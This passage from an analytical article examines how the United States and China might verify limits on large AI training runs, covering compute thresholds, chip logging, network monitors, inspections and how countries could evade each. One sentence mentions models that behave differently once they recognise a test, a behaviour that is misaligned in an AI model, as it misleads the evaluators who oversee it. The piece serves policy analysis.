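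Americans at a Brookings event in October were more cautious. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted regular dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents spreading across borders. He also proposed technical exchanges on problems such as models that behave differently once they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

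China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether the talks with Washington were enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also been gathering support for its approach. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

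The United States rejects this approach. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington opposed any central control of AI by international bodies. Trump spoke against global AI regulation again in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). International organisations run the inspections that China has accepted most readily, at chemical and civilian nuclear plants, so a similar body for AI would fit China's record better than it would fit current American policy. But Beijing gives up little by supporting UN governance while the UN has no AI inspectors to send.

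### What inspectors would count

To train an advanced model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. The chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A treaty could limit the total number of calculations in a training run. European law already uses this measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

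Suppose two countries agreed on a limit of 10²⁷ operations. Each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and, with its share of the servers and network, needs 2 kilowatts. The chip figures are rounded but close to those for recent chips.

| Chips | Power needed | Time to reach the limit | Time for an equally capable model after an eightfold gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 megawatts | 3.2 years | 145 days |
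| 100,000 | 200 megawatts | 116 days | 14 days |
| 470,000 | 940 megawatts | 25 days | 3 days |

The site in the last row is about the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Nobody could hide a site that large. A government could more easily hide 10,000 chips, which need only as much electricity as a medium-sized factory, but using them to train a model up to the limit would take more than three years.

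Better software shortens that time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to an eighth in two years, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips could then train an equally capable model in five months. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Missile limits have less of this problem, because a hidden missile doesn't become more destructive nearly as fast.

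Inspectors would also need to work faster than they did under New START. The largest site could finish a banned training run in 25 days, between two visits. An engineer could then copy the weights to another computer within hours, so destroying the original would not undo the violation.

### How a country could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could eventually combine six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Some rely on security features in the chips, others on separate devices attached to them, and the rest on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested. The table covers these methods and some simpler ones.

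| Method | What it can detect | How a country could evade it | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres and their approximate capacity | Use many small sites or existing factories | Little that rivals can't already see |
| Chip counts and supply records | Chips missing from declared sites | Smuggle chips or make them secretly | Customers and factory output |
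| Logs kept by chips | Undeclared training on those chips | Tamper with the logs or use other chips | Model weights, code and data |
| Devices on network cables | Many chips working on one model | Train with less communication between chips | Patterns of commercial and military use |
| Inspectors at data centres | Extra chips, false records and altered cabling | Move the work elsewhere | Site security, layout and customers |
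| Interviews with staff | Secret projects and false declarations | Coach or threaten employees | Anything the employees know |

Analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Grid connections and substations provide a second check, though a company can also generate power on site. Neither method shows what the chips are doing, so a site that serves millions of chatbot users may look the same from above as one that is training a new model.

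**Chip counts.** Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the machines and memory needed to produce them. Inspectors could compare factory records with the serial numbers of chips installed at declared sites, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. They would have more trouble finding chips that never entered the records. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central estimate. American officials would find it hard to trust a Chinese declaration when they are this unsure how many chips China already has. China's own chip factories add to the uncertainty.

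**Logs on the chips.** Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how chips could keep evidence of the training runs they took part in:

1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights it is working on.
2. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their logs.
3. The company hands over a record of the training run, including its code, data and saved copies of the weights.
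4. A computer that both sides trust checks the copies against the hashes. It then reruns short stretches of the training to see whether the code and data really lead from one copy to the next.

Inspectors would need to read only a small number of logs. If a company secretly used 5 per cent of a site's chips for a banned run, a random sample of 60 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip used in the run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), even at a site with 470,000 chips. But someone has to build the trusted computer, which raises the same difficulty as the sealed computers proposed for checking warheads. If the computer leaked data, a rival could copy a model that had cost billions of dollars to develop.

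**Network devices.** In ordinary training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors could attach monitors to the cables or check that no fast cables connect one group of chips to another. Researchers are finding ways to train models across distant sites with much less communication, which would weaken this check. Much of modern training also consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts, and these attempts are hard to tell apart from ordinary customer use.

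Inspectors at a data centre could count racks, read serial numbers and compare the electricity bill with the declared work. They would not need to see anyone's data, so the host could cover screens and restrict access to some rooms. Interviews with employees could uncover things that checking equipment would miss, especially a secret project at another site. An American engineer can talk to a journalist or a regulator, and a 2025 California law protects some AI workers who report serious risks. A Chinese engineer who spoke freely to foreign inspectors would take a much greater personal risk, so China would probably learn more from such interviews than the United States would.

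Limits on the use of AI would be harder to verify than limits on training. A company may need hundreds of thousands of chips to train a model but only a handful to run one copy of it. Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their best models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Inspectors could not track every copy, but an agreement could still cover the largest commercial services.

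### What carries over from the nuclear case

China's strongest reason for nuclear secrecy, the need to hide missiles from a first strike, mostly does not apply to large data centres. Satellites have already photographed these buildings, so an inspector's visit would not give away their location. Most of them belong to companies and serve civilian customers, like the chemical plants that China opens to international inspectors.

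There are two exceptions. China might fear that a rival would use details from inspection reports, such as those about power supplies and security, to plan sabotage. AI could also indirectly affect the survival of China's missiles by helping American analysts find mobile launchers in satellite images or submarines at sea. China would then have reason both to hide its own military AI and to want limits on America's.

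China's argument about unequal arsenals applies almost unchanged to computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the study could identify, and China about 15 per cent. That ratio of five to one is close to the six to one in warheads. If both countries froze their computing power, the American lead would become permanent. An equal ceiling near China's level would suit China, but the United States would have to switch off most of its chips.

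Chinese and American AI models are much closer in performance than the two countries are in computing power. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily. Benchmarks may understate the gap, but these scores suggest that an equal limit on the size of training runs would be less lopsided than a limit on total computing power. It would remove some of the advantage American companies get from having more chips and let Chinese companies keep most of their current capabilities.

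Export controls make any such deal harder. The United States already restricts China's supply of advanced chips, and Ng reports that new restrictions caused friction just before the Shenzhen summit. China could reasonably object to declaring all its chips to a government that is trying to stop it from getting more. A declaration would show American officials where smuggled chips had ended up and how well China's own chip factories were doing. China would probably want the controls eased in return, but the September talks did not cover the controls.

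American companies design most of the chips that would keep the logs, which gives Chinese officials a new reason to fear unequal intelligence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over alleged back doors in chips sold to China. Nvidia denied there were any. American lawmakers had recently proposed making exported chips report their location. In August, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. China's suspicion is therefore well founded, even if Nvidia's denial is true. The US government would be just as unwilling to rely on logs from chips designed by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

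The two sides could avoid some of this by using simple equipment, such as power meters and cable locks, that each could take apart and examine. They would get less information but would have less to fear from the equipment.

Institutions may be a smaller obstacle to verification in AI than in nuclear arms control. The military controls China's nuclear secrets, but in AI, trade officials lead the talks, private companies hold most of the information, and Chinese scientists still discuss verification in public with foreigners. In Venice in September 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University, called for research into ways for countries to verify each other's claims about AI safety. A related meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that countries could verify.

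These scientists do not speak for their government, and Beijing could stop them from discussing the subject. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. If China's leaders come to guard AI models as they guard warheads, data centres could become much harder to inspect than chemical plants.

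### American reluctance to be inspected

The United States would have at least as much to hide as China. Its companies have the most advanced models, and a visitor who learned how they protect the weights might help someone steal them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four of these companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. If data centres subject to inspection also handled secret military work, American officials would want to keep inspectors out of parts of them. China's army could use commercial data centres too, so each side would suspect the other of hiding a banned training run in the areas closed to inspectors.

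American law shows how Washington might treat foreign inspectors. The 1998 act that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. A president who wanted to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would also face industry objections about company secrets. The same concern helped defeat the biological weapons protocol in 2001, and the industry raising it now would be much richer.

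Trump has shown no wish to try either. He said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews. Both governments may also prefer to wait until they know what the technology can do for their armed forces. Perry World House lists this wish for flexibility early in a technology's adoption as one of the obstacles to agreement.

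The two countries could begin by exchanging lists of their data centres above 100 megawatts, for example, which neither has much reason to refuse. Each could check most of the other's list by satellite, and neither would have to admit inspectors or reveal any code. The lists would not limit anything, but China has never given the United States even a comparable list of its missile silos. The need to protect its second-strike capability would not explain a refusal, and its agreement would be good evidence that its nuclear secrecy does not extend to AI.
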